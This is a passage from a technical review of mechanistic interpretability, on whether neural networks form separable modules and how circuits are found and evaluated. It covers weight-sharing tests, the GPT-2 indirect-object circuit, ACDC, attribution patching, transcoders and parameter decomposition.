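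The LSTM showed an almost perfect double dissociation, with an index of about 0.97, between two instances of the same function. A strong double dissociation thus shows that two mechanisms are separate, but not that they perform different functions.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on whether the operations were alike. They suggest that the difficulty is routing. To reuse an adder, a network must get numbers from different places into the same format, but the weights that carry the numbers to the adder also transform them. In another experiment, a network learned a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled in a different order. Only the first layer needed to change between tasks, but the network used mostly new weights for each task until it ran out of free ones.

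Csordás and colleagues tested whether networks reuse the same weights for a rule in SCAN, a small artificial language in which a command such as "jump twice" translates into two jump actions. They trained networks on the full range of commands, then trained masks to keep only the weights needed for a restricted set in which "jump" never appeared in combination with other words. The restricted set still required every rule, since other verbs appeared with "twice". If the networks used the same weights for "twice" with every verb, the masks should have kept those weights. But the masked networks did much worse on combinations with "jump", and in one of them the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for the jump action. Csordás and colleagues infer that the networks had learned separate weights for particular combinations.

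This seems plausible, but the experiment allows another explanation. The mask might have kept a general rule for "twice" but removed the connections through which "jump" reaches it, because the network doesn't need those connections when "jump" appears alone. The double-addition experiment is better evidence against reuse because it includes the inverted masks.

### Overlapping circuits for related operations

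A language task with known parts allows a closer look at how related functions share neurons. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to carry out ten operations on strings of symbols. Six of them change a single string. Applied to ABCD, they give:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Copy | ABCD |
| Echo | ABCDD |
| Repeat | ABCDABCD |
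| Reverse | DCBA |
| Swap | DBCA |
| Shift | BCDA |

The other four join two strings or delete one of them. The model scored at least 94% on each of the six operations above and between 83% and 100% on the rest.

For each operation, Mondorf and colleagues trained a mask that keeps some neurons active and fixes the others at their average values. The training objective rewards outputs close to the full model's and penalises each neuron kept active. As a check, they applied the method to transformers whose circuits they had written by hand, and it recovered every neuron correctly. In the trained model, the circuits ranged from 13% of the neurons for copying to 39% for one of the joining operations.

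Most pairs of circuits had an intersection over union between 0.20 and 0.30. The highest among the six single-string operations was 0.42, for reverse and swap. These overlaps are larger than chance would produce. Reverse and swap each use 16% of the neurons, and two random selections of that size would have an intersection over union of about 0.09. Some of the excess probably reflects the model's architecture. For example, the copy circuit keeps many neurons in the attention layers that carry information from the input string to the output, and few elsewhere in the second half of the model. Other operations presumably need those attention layers too.

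Mondorf and colleagues ran each circuit on the other operations to see what the circuits have in common functionally. They measured cross-task faithfulness, where 1 means that the circuit gives the same output probabilities as the full model. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on swap overall, but only 0.01 at the positions where the correct answers differ. The overall score therefore isn't evidence of a shared mechanism. The circuit was simply copying, which gets part of swap right because copying and swapping ABCD both put B and C in the middle.

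Some circuits could perform an operation besides their own. The echo, repeat and swap circuits copied strings with accuracies of 83%, 90% and 65%, while the copy circuit got almost none of their tasks right. One would expect this if those operations used copying as a step. However, the repeat circuit contains only 42% of the neurons in the copy circuit, and it copies nearly as well as the full model. At least two substantially different sets of neurons seem able to copy a string, so neither can simply be called *the* copying module.

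Mondorf and colleagues then combined circuits by keeping every neuron that belonged to either one:

| Neurons kept | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat circuit | 90% | 6% | 86% | 12% |
| Reverse circuit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Both circuits | 80% | 78% | 69% | 10% |

The combined circuit could echo the last symbol, which neither circuit could do alone. Similarly, joining the swap and reverse circuits raised accuracy on the shift task to 33%, when the separate circuits had scored 7% and 0%. Mondorf and colleagues take these results as a sign of some modularity.

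The last column suggests the opposite, because the combined circuit contains every neuron of the reverse circuit but has almost completely lost the ability to reverse. If the reverse circuit were an independent module, switching on more neurons should not have disabled it. The method may be partly responsible, since the experimenters fixed the remaining neurons at their average values for repeating, not for reversing. That still means the reverse circuit works only when the neurons outside it have suitable values.

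These experiments test what each circuit can do alone, not whether removing it would leave the other operations intact. Mondorf and colleagues also warn that their circuits may omit neurons that the full model uses, and that replacing neurons with zeros instead of averages produces noticeably different circuits. The model is small and learned only these operations, so the amount of overlap may not carry over to general language models.

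### Subspaces in recurrent networks

All the tests so far look for modules made of weights or neurons. Saha and colleagues repeated a well-known comparison between two kinds of recurrent network and also allowed the modules to be subspaces. Each network has 256 units and learns 11 tasks like those neuroscientists give to monkeys, such as pointing away from a stimulus or choosing the stronger of two. One kind of network uses the softplus activation function, a smooth version of ReLU, and the other uses tanh, which maps every input to a value between −1 and 1.

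Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues had earlier found groups of specialised units in softplus networks but not in tanh networks. Saha and colleagues reproduced this for two tasks with no computation in common, pointing away from a stimulus ("Anti") and choosing the stronger stimulus ("DM1"). They called a unit specialised if the variance of its activity was at least three times as large during one task as during the other. By this standard, 74% of softplus units and 30% of tanh units were specialised.

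They then learned a separation at each level of their hierarchy, silenced one part at every time step, and measured accuracy on new trials. The double dissociation indices were:

| Parts may be | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces at right angles (after a rotation) | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces at any angle (after a linear map) | 0.70 | 0.47 |

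Both kinds of network scored above 95% on all 11 tasks. Two equally successful networks can therefore differ at the level of units as much as this test allows, with a clear double dissociation in one and none in the other. Assigning units to the two tasks in a different way raised the tanh network's index only to 0.08. The networks differ much less at the level of subspaces, and an experimenter who looked only at units would have missed most of the tanh network's organisation.

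In these tasks, a response counts as correct if it falls within 36 degrees of the target, so random pointing succeeds 20% of the time. The index therefore has a practical maximum of about 0.8, reached if damage reduces a network to guessing. The softplus result is close to this maximum, while the tanh result indicates partial separation. The softplus network scored lower for a linear map than for a rotation, which must be due to an imperfect search, because every rotation is a linear map.

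The separation disappears when tasks overlap. Saha and colleagues also tested DM1 against two variants, one with a delay between the stimuli and one with a second set of stimuli to ignore. Even with the most favourable settings, the index never exceeded 0.052 for either kind of network. This fits the conclusion of Csordás and colleagues that shared inputs and outputs encourage sharing, and it probably means the tasks use common machinery for comparing stimuli. That machinery might itself be a module, but the test can't identify it because it is designed to find one part per task. Either way, a network can do 11 tasks well without having 11 separable parts.

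### Whether the learned map creates the separation

A natural objection is that a flexible enough map could split almost any network into two apparently independent parts. In that case, the separation would come from the experimenters' search and not from the network. Saha and colleagues tested this in ten further tanh networks that see moving coloured dots and must report either the direction of motion or the colour, depending on a cue. No grouping of units and no rotation separated the two jobs, but a linear map did:

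| Part removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion subspace | 51% | 84% |
| Colour subspace | 85% | 56% |
| Everything outside the two subspaces | 72% | 72% |

Removing the motion subspace reduces motion decisions to guessing, which is right 50% of the time because each decision has two possible answers. The index is about 0.28, but it could hardly have exceeded 0.37, because accuracy was 87% before the removal.

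For each network, the experimenters then tried 100 random maps that stretch the space by the same amounts as the learned one but in other directions. These gave an average index of 0.0009. Maps learned after shuffling the correct answers among trials gave 0.010. If flexibility alone could produce the separation, the shuffled answers should have produced about as much of it as the real ones. The failures on overlapping tasks also count against the objection, because the method was just as flexible there and produced no separation.

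These controls answer the objection well for the motion and colour networks. Saha and colleagues didn't run the random and shuffled controls on the 11-task networks, so the evidence for those is less direct.

A more limited worry is that the method finds the best separation between two chosen tasks, whereas a module in the full sense should be removable with little effect on *any* other task. Nobody has shown that removing the subspace for Anti spares the remaining nine tasks as well as DM1, and Saha and colleagues leave separations into more than two parts to future work. The last row of the table also shows that the motion and colour networks have a shared component whose removal impairs both decisions by the same amount. Two tasks can therefore show a clear double dissociation and still depend on a shared component.

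### Evidence from vision and language models

According to the methods section of Saha and colleagues' paper, they ablated only the recurrent networks and scored the larger vision and language models by retrieval. The abstract, however, describes content and style in the vision models, and grammar and meaning in the language models, as separating under ablation.

In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, a linear map separated a style subspace from a content subspace. An image's nearest neighbours in the style subspace included 16 times as many images in the same style as its nearest neighbours in the content subspace did. When the two parts had to be sets of neurons, the ratio was 1.1. In GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, the corresponding scores for grammar were 0.95 for a linear map and 0.00 for sets of neurons, on a scale where 0 means that the two parts retrieve grammatical matches equally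 well. In ResNets, an older family of image classifiers, even a linear map barely separated content from style.

The random-label control worked here too, since the separation vanished when Saha and colleagues shuffled the content and style labels for Swin-Base. They also tried to separate the content of a digit image from the digit's category. This should be impossible because the content determines the category, and the method failed, as expected. Some of the successful maps were extreme, with condition numbers around 10,000, which remains a concern, but much milder maps also produced the separation.

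Information can be retrievable from a subspace without the model using it, as Saha and colleagues' own motion and colour experiment shows. A standard method found one direction in each network that closely tracked the strength of the motion and another that tracked the colour. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. An analysis limited to what these directions encode would therefore have identified two parts, neither of which the network needed.

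The ablation study by Han and colleagues is still the best evidence of functional modularity in large language models. Unlike the retrieval scores, its results come from damaging working models, and the resulting impairment was mostly limited to one domain.

Golechha and colleagues' results for language models seem to conflict with it. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma model on chemistry questions from several categories, with and without the term that rewards clusters. Hardly any cluster specialised in a category in either version, and the version trained with the term performed worse. In GPT-2, the term made the clusters less interchangeable. After ordinary fine-tuning, three or four of the four clusters could often each give the right answer alone, but with the term, usually no more than one or two could. However, in one test, for about 80% of the samples no single cluster was enough, so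 the clusters had hardly become self-sufficient.

The two findings probably don't conflict, because the two groups chose parts of the network differently. Han and colleagues selected neurons by their importance for a task, wherever they were in the model, while Golechha and colleagues divided layers into arbitrary blocks. If 1,000 neurons matter for chemistry and another 1,000 for history, all scattered at random, each of four equal blocks contains about 250 of each kind. Silencing a block then harms performance on both subjects about equally, even though the two sets don't overlap. A network can therefore have functional modules that don't match an experimenter's blocks.

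Chemistry categories are also more similar to each other than the domains Han and colleagues compared are. Two kinds of chemistry question may share most of their vocabulary and reasoning, much as the overlapping tasks in the recurrent networks all involve comparing stimuli. A model could therefore have separable parts for language and physical reasoning but not for different branches of chemistry.

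Some language models have separate parts by design. In a mixture of experts, a router sends each input to a few of many sub-networks. Golechha and colleagues cite two versions. In gradient routing, the designers decide in advance which task each expert will learn, partly so that they can later remove an ability. In MONET, the experts specialise during training without assigned tasks. Golechha and colleagues also cite a method that groups a trained model's neurons into experts and runs only some of them for each input. If the model still performs well, it didn't need all its neurons for every input, but the same neurons may still serve many tasks. Good performance by a model with built-in experts shows that a divided architecture can succeed. It isn't evidence that ordinary training would have produced the division, or that the experts divide the work by subject.

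## How circuits are found in trained networks

A circuit is a subgraph of a network's components that researchers credit with one behaviour. Mondorf and colleagues trained masks to find circuits, but most circuit research replaces the activity of individual components and measures how the network's answer changes. Researchers look for a circuit only when the network already succeeds at a task, and they judge the circuit largely by how well it performs that task on its own.

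### From a behaviour to a circuit

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the procedure that earlier circuit studies had followed by hand. With the usual final check added, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose a behaviour, write prompts that produce it, and choose a metric for how strongly the network shows it.
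2. Write a corrupted version of each prompt that is similar but lacks the information the behaviour depends on.
3. Treat the network as a graph. The nodes might be attention heads and MLP layers, single neurons, or any of these at each token position separately. An edge is a path by which one node's output reaches another.
4. Run the network on the corrupted prompt and store its activations. Then run it on the clean prompt, but overwrite one activation with the stored one, and measure the change in the metric. This is activation patching.
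5. Keep the nodes or edges whose replacement makes a substantial difference.
6. Run this circuit alone, with everything outside it fixed at corrupted or average values.

In a behaviour called Greater-Than, the language model GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. In the corrupted prompts, the first year ends in 01, so almost any ending would make sense. The metric is the probability of endings above 17 minus the probability of the others. If overwriting one attention head's activation with its value from a corrupted prompt makes "12" about as probable as "18", that head probably helps carry information about the 17.

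Researchers disagree about what to overwrite an activation with. Zero is the simplest choice, but later components may rely on a node's usual level of activity, so a zero can disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to the task. Using the node's average activation avoids this. Conmy and colleagues prefer the activation from a corrupted prompt, because zeros and averages may both be values the network never produces.

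The choice of graph in Step 3 limits what the search can find. If the nodes are attention heads, the result will be a set of heads, even if the network divides its work between subspaces that several heads share.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022). The paper studies how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to get this answer is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

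Their metric was the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores to probabilities, and a difference of *d* between two logits makes one token $e^d$ times as probable as the other. Over 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's by an average of 3.56, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 35. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of cases but gave it an average probability of only 49%, since other words could also follow. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses this task as a test bed, reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model. The lower accuracy probably reflects a stricter standard or different prompts, so the measured success rate depends on how the task is set up and scored.

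For the corrupted sentences, Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. A head can matter by writing the answer itself or by supplying information to another head that does. Ordinary patching doesn't distinguish these, because changing one head alters everything after it. They therefore introduced path patching, which replaces one head's activation but holds all the other heads at their clean values, so the change can reach the output only directly or through the MLPs.

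Starting from the output, they found the heads that affect it directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on back towards the input. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
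| Induction | 4 | Signal the same thing by finding the word that followed the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Copy the name if the Name Movers are missing |

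Three of the heads in the Duplicate Token and Induction rows are weaker versions with less distinct attention. The 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144, but each belongs to the circuit only at particular token positions, so the circuit includes 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

Wang and colleagues used more than attention patterns to label the heads. To check that Name Movers copy names in general, they computed what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For Name Movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

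They also used activation patching to work out what the S-Inhibition heads transmit. The signal might identify the repeated name ("avoid John") or its place in the sentence ("avoid the second name"). They took these heads' outputs from altered sentences and inserted them into the run on the original. If the other sentence has the two names in the opposite order, for example, the inserted position signal points to where Mary now stands. The logit differences were:

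| Name signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From a random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting both the position signal and the name signal made the model prefer John almost as strongly as it had preferred Mary. Inverting the position alone reversed the answer, but inverting the name alone did not, so the position matters more. The experiment changed four heads and the answer changed in the predicted direction, which is strong evidence about what those heads do.

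When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by a surprisingly small 5%, because other heads, the Backup Name Movers, began to do the copying. The researchers suspect that training with dropout made the model robust to such losses. An experimenter who looked only at the score after removing the Name Movers would have concluded that they hardly mattered.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

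A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the full network's behaviour when it runs with everything else ablated. With *m* for the metric, *M* for the full model, *C* for the circuit and ∅ for an empty circuit, in which every component is ablated, the usual score is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the model, and 0 means that it does no better than having no circuit at all. The indirect-object circuit had a logit difference of 3.10, against 3.56 for the model. Wang and colleagues divided one by the other and reported 87%, which equals the normalised score if an empty circuit scores 0. The correction matters more for metrics on which guessing earns something, as in the invented example in the lower row:

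| Metric | Model | Circuit | Empty circuit | Simple ratio | Normalised faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3.56 | 3.10 | 0 (assumed) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy in choosing between two names | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

A faithful circuit can still omit much of what the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical copies of a mechanism and needs only one. Either copy alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation should include both. Wang and colleagues therefore also test completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to remain similar when they lose the same heads. For any set *K* of heads in the circuit, the difference

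$$|m(C \setminus K) - m(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. In the example with two copies, removing the known copy leaves the circuit with nothing but leaves the model working.

There are too many possible sets of heads to try them all. The differences were small when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they chose heads one by one to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. The circuit therefore failed the hardest version of the test, and the sets that produced the large differences usually had no obvious interpretation.

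Their remaining criterion is minimality, which excludes unnecessary parts. For each head, they looked for a set of other heads to remove first, so that removing the head as well would make a clear difference. A backup head, for instance, shows its effect only after the main ones have been removed. Every head passed, but some only barely, with effects as small as 1% of the original logit difference.

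A simpler circuit that left out the backup, negative and weaker heads was about as faithful as the full circuit. It was less complete than the full circuit when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads, and both circuits did equally badly on the hardest completeness test. If the researchers had measured only faithfulness, they would have had no reason to include the extra heads.

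All these scores cover only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left every MLP layer active, even when they ran the circuit "alone". Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore complete the task only in combination with layers that the researchers did not analyse.

Knowledge of the circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating *both* names should make it choose the wrong one more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

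### The pruning loop of ACDC

Finding this circuit took a great deal of manual work. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC, for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. It measures how far a circuit's predictions are from the model's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where *P* and *Q* are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to each possible next token *x*. The divergence is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The loop is short:

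1. Start with the whole graph as the circuit, and choose a threshold τ.
2. Visit the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
3. At each node, take one incoming edge at a time and make it carry its activation from the corrupted prompt.
4. If this increases the divergence by less than τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.

Suppose τ is 0.05 and the divergence so far is 0.10. If corrupting an edge raises the divergence to 0.12, ACDC deletes the edge and uses 0.12 as the new baseline. If corrupting the next edge raises it to 0.20, ACDC keeps that edge. A larger τ gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely.

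On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and the edges included every type of component in their circuit. This is a good result for the algorithm, but the manual circuit is an imperfect standard because, as Conmy and colleagues point out, the people who found it may have included unnecessary edges and missed important ones.

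The results depend considerably on the settings. In one case, even the order in which ACDC tested the edges made a difference. This could happen when one edge can back up another. If either of two edges is enough, ACDC deletes the one it tests first and then has to keep the other. The type of ablation also matters. On two tiny transformers that implement a known algorithm, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

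The metric also determines which parts the search keeps. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference on the indirect-object task, ACDC never recovered the Negative Name Movers. These heads lower the logit difference, so a search for high scores will always delete them, even though the model uses them on every such sentence. With the divergence as the metric, ACDC recovered them only at very small thresholds.

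### Estimating patches from gradients

ACDC is slow because it runs the network again for every edge. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. If *c* is a component's activation on the clean prompt and *c*\* its activation on the corrupted one, the effect of swapping them is approximately

$$m(c^*) - m(c) \approx (c^* - c)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial c}$$

The formula assumes that the gradient stays constant from *c* to *c*\*. A single backward pass, the same calculation used in training, gives the gradients for all the components at once. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) states that the method needs two forward passes and one backward pass. For 100 pairs of prompts, that makes 300 passes, whereas patching 32,000 edges one at a time would take 3.2 million.

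This approximation reduces accuracy. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with the true effects of patching and found a fairly weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$). On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. For the edge with the largest estimate, the error arose because the metric's curve flattened out between the clean and corrupted activations. Suppose, for illustration, that the metric changes by 2λ − λ² as λ runs from 0 (the clean activation) to 1 (the corrupted one). The slope at the start is 2, so the formula predicts a change of 2, but the actual change is 1.

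A common remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between λ = 0 and λ = 1. In the example, the slopes at λ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, and their average is 1, the right answer. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses a version of this method for edges, called EAP-IG. Although its estimates are rough, attribution patching still outperformed ACDC in the 2023 comparison, presumably because it ranked the important edges above the others even where it got their sizes wrong.

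Researchers used to choose the circuit size when they evaluated a method, which made methods hard to compare. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, evaluates each method on circuits of many sizes and plots faithfulness against size. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), for example, tests sizes from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. *MIB* computes two scores from the curve. CPR is the area under the curve and is higher for circuits that do the task well. CMD is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and is lower for circuits that behave like the model. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.2 does the task better than the model, so it improves CPR but worsens CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a competition that used the same two scores.

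Separating these goals is an improvement, because an explanation of a model should also account for the model's weaknesses. Neither score is entirely satisfactory. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization* notes that a method that correctly identifies components with a negative effect may include them in a small circuit, which lowers the circuit's faithfulness and worsens its CMD. The choice of ablation also matters as much here as it does for ACDC. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable-looking changes to the ablation procedure often altered a circuit's faithfulness significantly, so a figure such as 87% depends on how the rest of the network was ablated as well as on the circuit.

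### Circuits of learned features

Researchers still use these methods, but much of the later work builds the graph from different units. Heads and neurons often take part in several unrelated computations, so a circuit made of them can be faithful and still hard to interpret. One response is to learn a new set of units, called features, each meant to correspond to one recognisable property of the text. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers had extracted features from models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

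A transcoder does this for an MLP layer. It is a small network with a much wider hidden layer, which takes the same input *x* as the MLP and learns to approximate its output:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b) \qquad \text{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}f + b'$$

Training also restricts how many features in *f* can be active at once, either with a penalty or a fixed limit. A cross-layer transcoder lets one feature contribute to the output of several layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan. One feature might respond to the name and another to sport, and together they might activate a later feature for a discussion of basketball.

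Researchers can replace a model's MLPs with transcoders and trace an attribution graph for a single prompt in the resulting substitute model. The graph's nodes are the features active on that prompt, and its edges show how much each feature contributes directly to later ones. If a feature has an activation of 3, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to another feature's input, the edge between them has a strength of 1.5. When the attention patterns are held fixed, these contributions add up, so researchers can work back from the answer to the features most responsible for it. Anthropic's researchers used such graphs to find the separate paths a Claude model uses to add 36 and 59.

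The graph describes the substitute model, which may compute the same output differently from the original. The substitute also usually performs worse. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a case in which 16 million learned features replaced the activity of one layer of GPT-4. The resulting model performed only as well as GPT-4 would have with 10% of its training compute.

Researchers also decide in advance how many features there can be. If they allow more, a broad feature may split into several narrow ones. For example, a feature for commas in general may split into one for commas in lists and one for commas in dates. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on their small language model with room for either 4,000 or 32,000 features, and nearly all the features were used in both cases. The number of parts in such a circuit therefore reflects the researchers' choice at least as much as the network.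 Sparsity is an assumption too, because training would push the transcoder towards a few active features per token even if the original layer used everything at once.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up the network's own weights, so nothing has to replace an MLP. The most recent version is adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, which Bushnaq and colleagues applied to the four-layer language model mentioned earlier. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

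$$W \approx \sum_c \vec{U}_c\vec{V}_c^{\top}$$

Each piece measures the activity along one direction, $\vec{V}_c$, and writes a proportional amount along another, $\vec{U}_c$. The scrambled linear network from the discussion of equivalent networks is a convenient example. Its hidden units were $h_1 = 2x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 + x_2$, so its first weight matrix splits as

$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

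One piece handles $x_1$ and the other handles $x_2$, although both hidden units serve both jobs. But the same matrix also splits into one piece for each hidden unit:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both sums are correct, so choosing between them requires a further criterion. Under VPD, the better split is the one that needs fewer pieces on each input. If $x_2$ is 0, the split by input needs one piece and the split by hidden unit needs both, so the split by input would be better under VPD.

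To apply this criterion, a second network learns to predict how important each piece is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of *g* may run at any strength between *g* and 1, so a piece with an importance of 1 must stay fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can be on, off or anywhere in between. Training adjusts the pieces and the predictions together to make the importances as low as possible while keeping the model's output nearly the same at any strengths within these ranges. There are far too many combinations of strengths to try them all, so training samples some at random and uses an adversarial search to look for those that change the output most.

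The requirement covers combinations because pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5. Switching both off leaves the score unchanged, so a method that only removed all the supposedly idle pieces together could classify both as unimportant. Switching off just one changes the score by 5, so VPD has to count both as important.

The model has 24 weight matrices, not counting those that convert between tokens and activations. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 were used, and on average 205 of these, about 2%, mattered at any one token. In separate runs they allowed from half to four times as many pieces, and the number used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a somewhat different count). This is an advantage over transcoders because it suggests that the number of pieces depends on the model and not just on how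 many the researchers allowed.

Many of the pieces have a recognisable role. In one attention layer, a pair of pieces directs attention to the previous token in several heads at once. Ablating one of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating most other pieces of that type changed average attention very little. A search over whole heads would mainly have identified the head in that layer where this behaviour is strongest. As a proof of concept, the researchers also used the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts words about emotions.

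The decomposition is far from perfect. With every piece switched on, the model worked almost as well as the original, but with just the pieces whose importance was above zero, it performed only as well as the original had after about 12% of its training. The adversarial search also found combinations of pieces that made the output diverge from the original's, by 0.83 after 20 steps and by 25 after 160 steps, when the predictions no longer resembled the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but this is still a large discrepancy for pieces that the method had labelled unimportant.

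VPD assumes less about the location of a network's parts than the other methods, since a piece can span any number of neurons or heads within a layer. It still assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, and its training rewards decompositions that fit this assumption. If the assumption were false, VPD would still produce pieces, but either most of them would be needed at every token or the output would change when the pieces judged unimportant varied. The strength of the evidence from the low count of 205 therefore depends on the robustness tests that accompany it.

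### Pruning for a single answer

Even 205 pieces at each token are too many to follow by eye, so Bushnaq and colleagues prune further to explain a particular prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the pieces responsible, they learn new importances that need only preserve this prediction. They then draw an attribution graph and estimate the strength of each edge from gradients.

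The graph has 150 pieces. One of its main routes starts at "princess", passes through a piece in the first layer that responds to female names and related words, among other things, and reaches the output through attention in the last layer. Ablating the last piece on this route changed the model's top prediction to "his", so the route is part of the original model's computation and not just a pattern in the graph.

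Keeping only these 150 pieces raised the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 1.000, presumably because the pruning removed pieces that favoured other words. The pruned model thus overstated the probability given by the model it was meant to explain. When the researchers instead set the discarded pieces to the most damaging strengths they could find, the probability fell to 0.443, so the graph leaves out some of the relevant computation.

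Bushnaq and colleagues also pruned without the random and adversarial tests, as most circuit studies do. The graphs became much smaller and often looked easy to interpret, and many did the task far better than the original model, with close to 100% accuracy. The team considers these graphs unfaithful because they omit pieces the model depends on, and suspects the same problem affects much of the literature on finding subnetworks with masks. Inverting the masks, as Csordás and colleagues do, is only a partial safeguard, because it tests whether the network depends on the selected weights, not whether it normally uses others too.

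## Whether finding a circuit shows that a network is modular

A faithful circuit is evidence that certain parts of a network are enough to produce one behaviour. A module must also be removable with little effect on the network's other behaviours. Researchers could therefore find a faithful circuit for every task a model performs without finding any modules.

### Circuits that share their parts

The small network that reported the larger of two numbers, the smaller and the gap used one hidden unit, *r*, for all three jobs. Suppose it also has a second hidden unit, *s*, for a fourth job, which is to report *a* if *a* is positive and zero otherwise. For *a* = 5 and *b* = 3:

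| Intervention | Larger | Smaller | Gap | Positive part of *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Keep *r*, silence *s* | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Keep *s*, silence *r* | 3 | 5 | −2 | 5 |

Reporting the larger number requires *r* but not *s*, so the circuit for this job contains half of the hidden units. It is perfectly faithful, and silencing it ruins the answer. But the circuits for the smaller number and the gap contain the same hidden unit, so silencing it ruins those answers too. An experimenter who tested only the first job would not find this out. (Cutting one of the unit's outgoing links would still disable a single job.)

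Li and Subramani (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026) tested whether circuits in language models are specific to their tasks. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated the importance of every attention head and MLP block from gradients and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit was the set of components in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They then set the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

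Removing many components at once harms a model whichever ones they are. Li and Subramani therefore also removed random sets from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and MLP blocks, and defined

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

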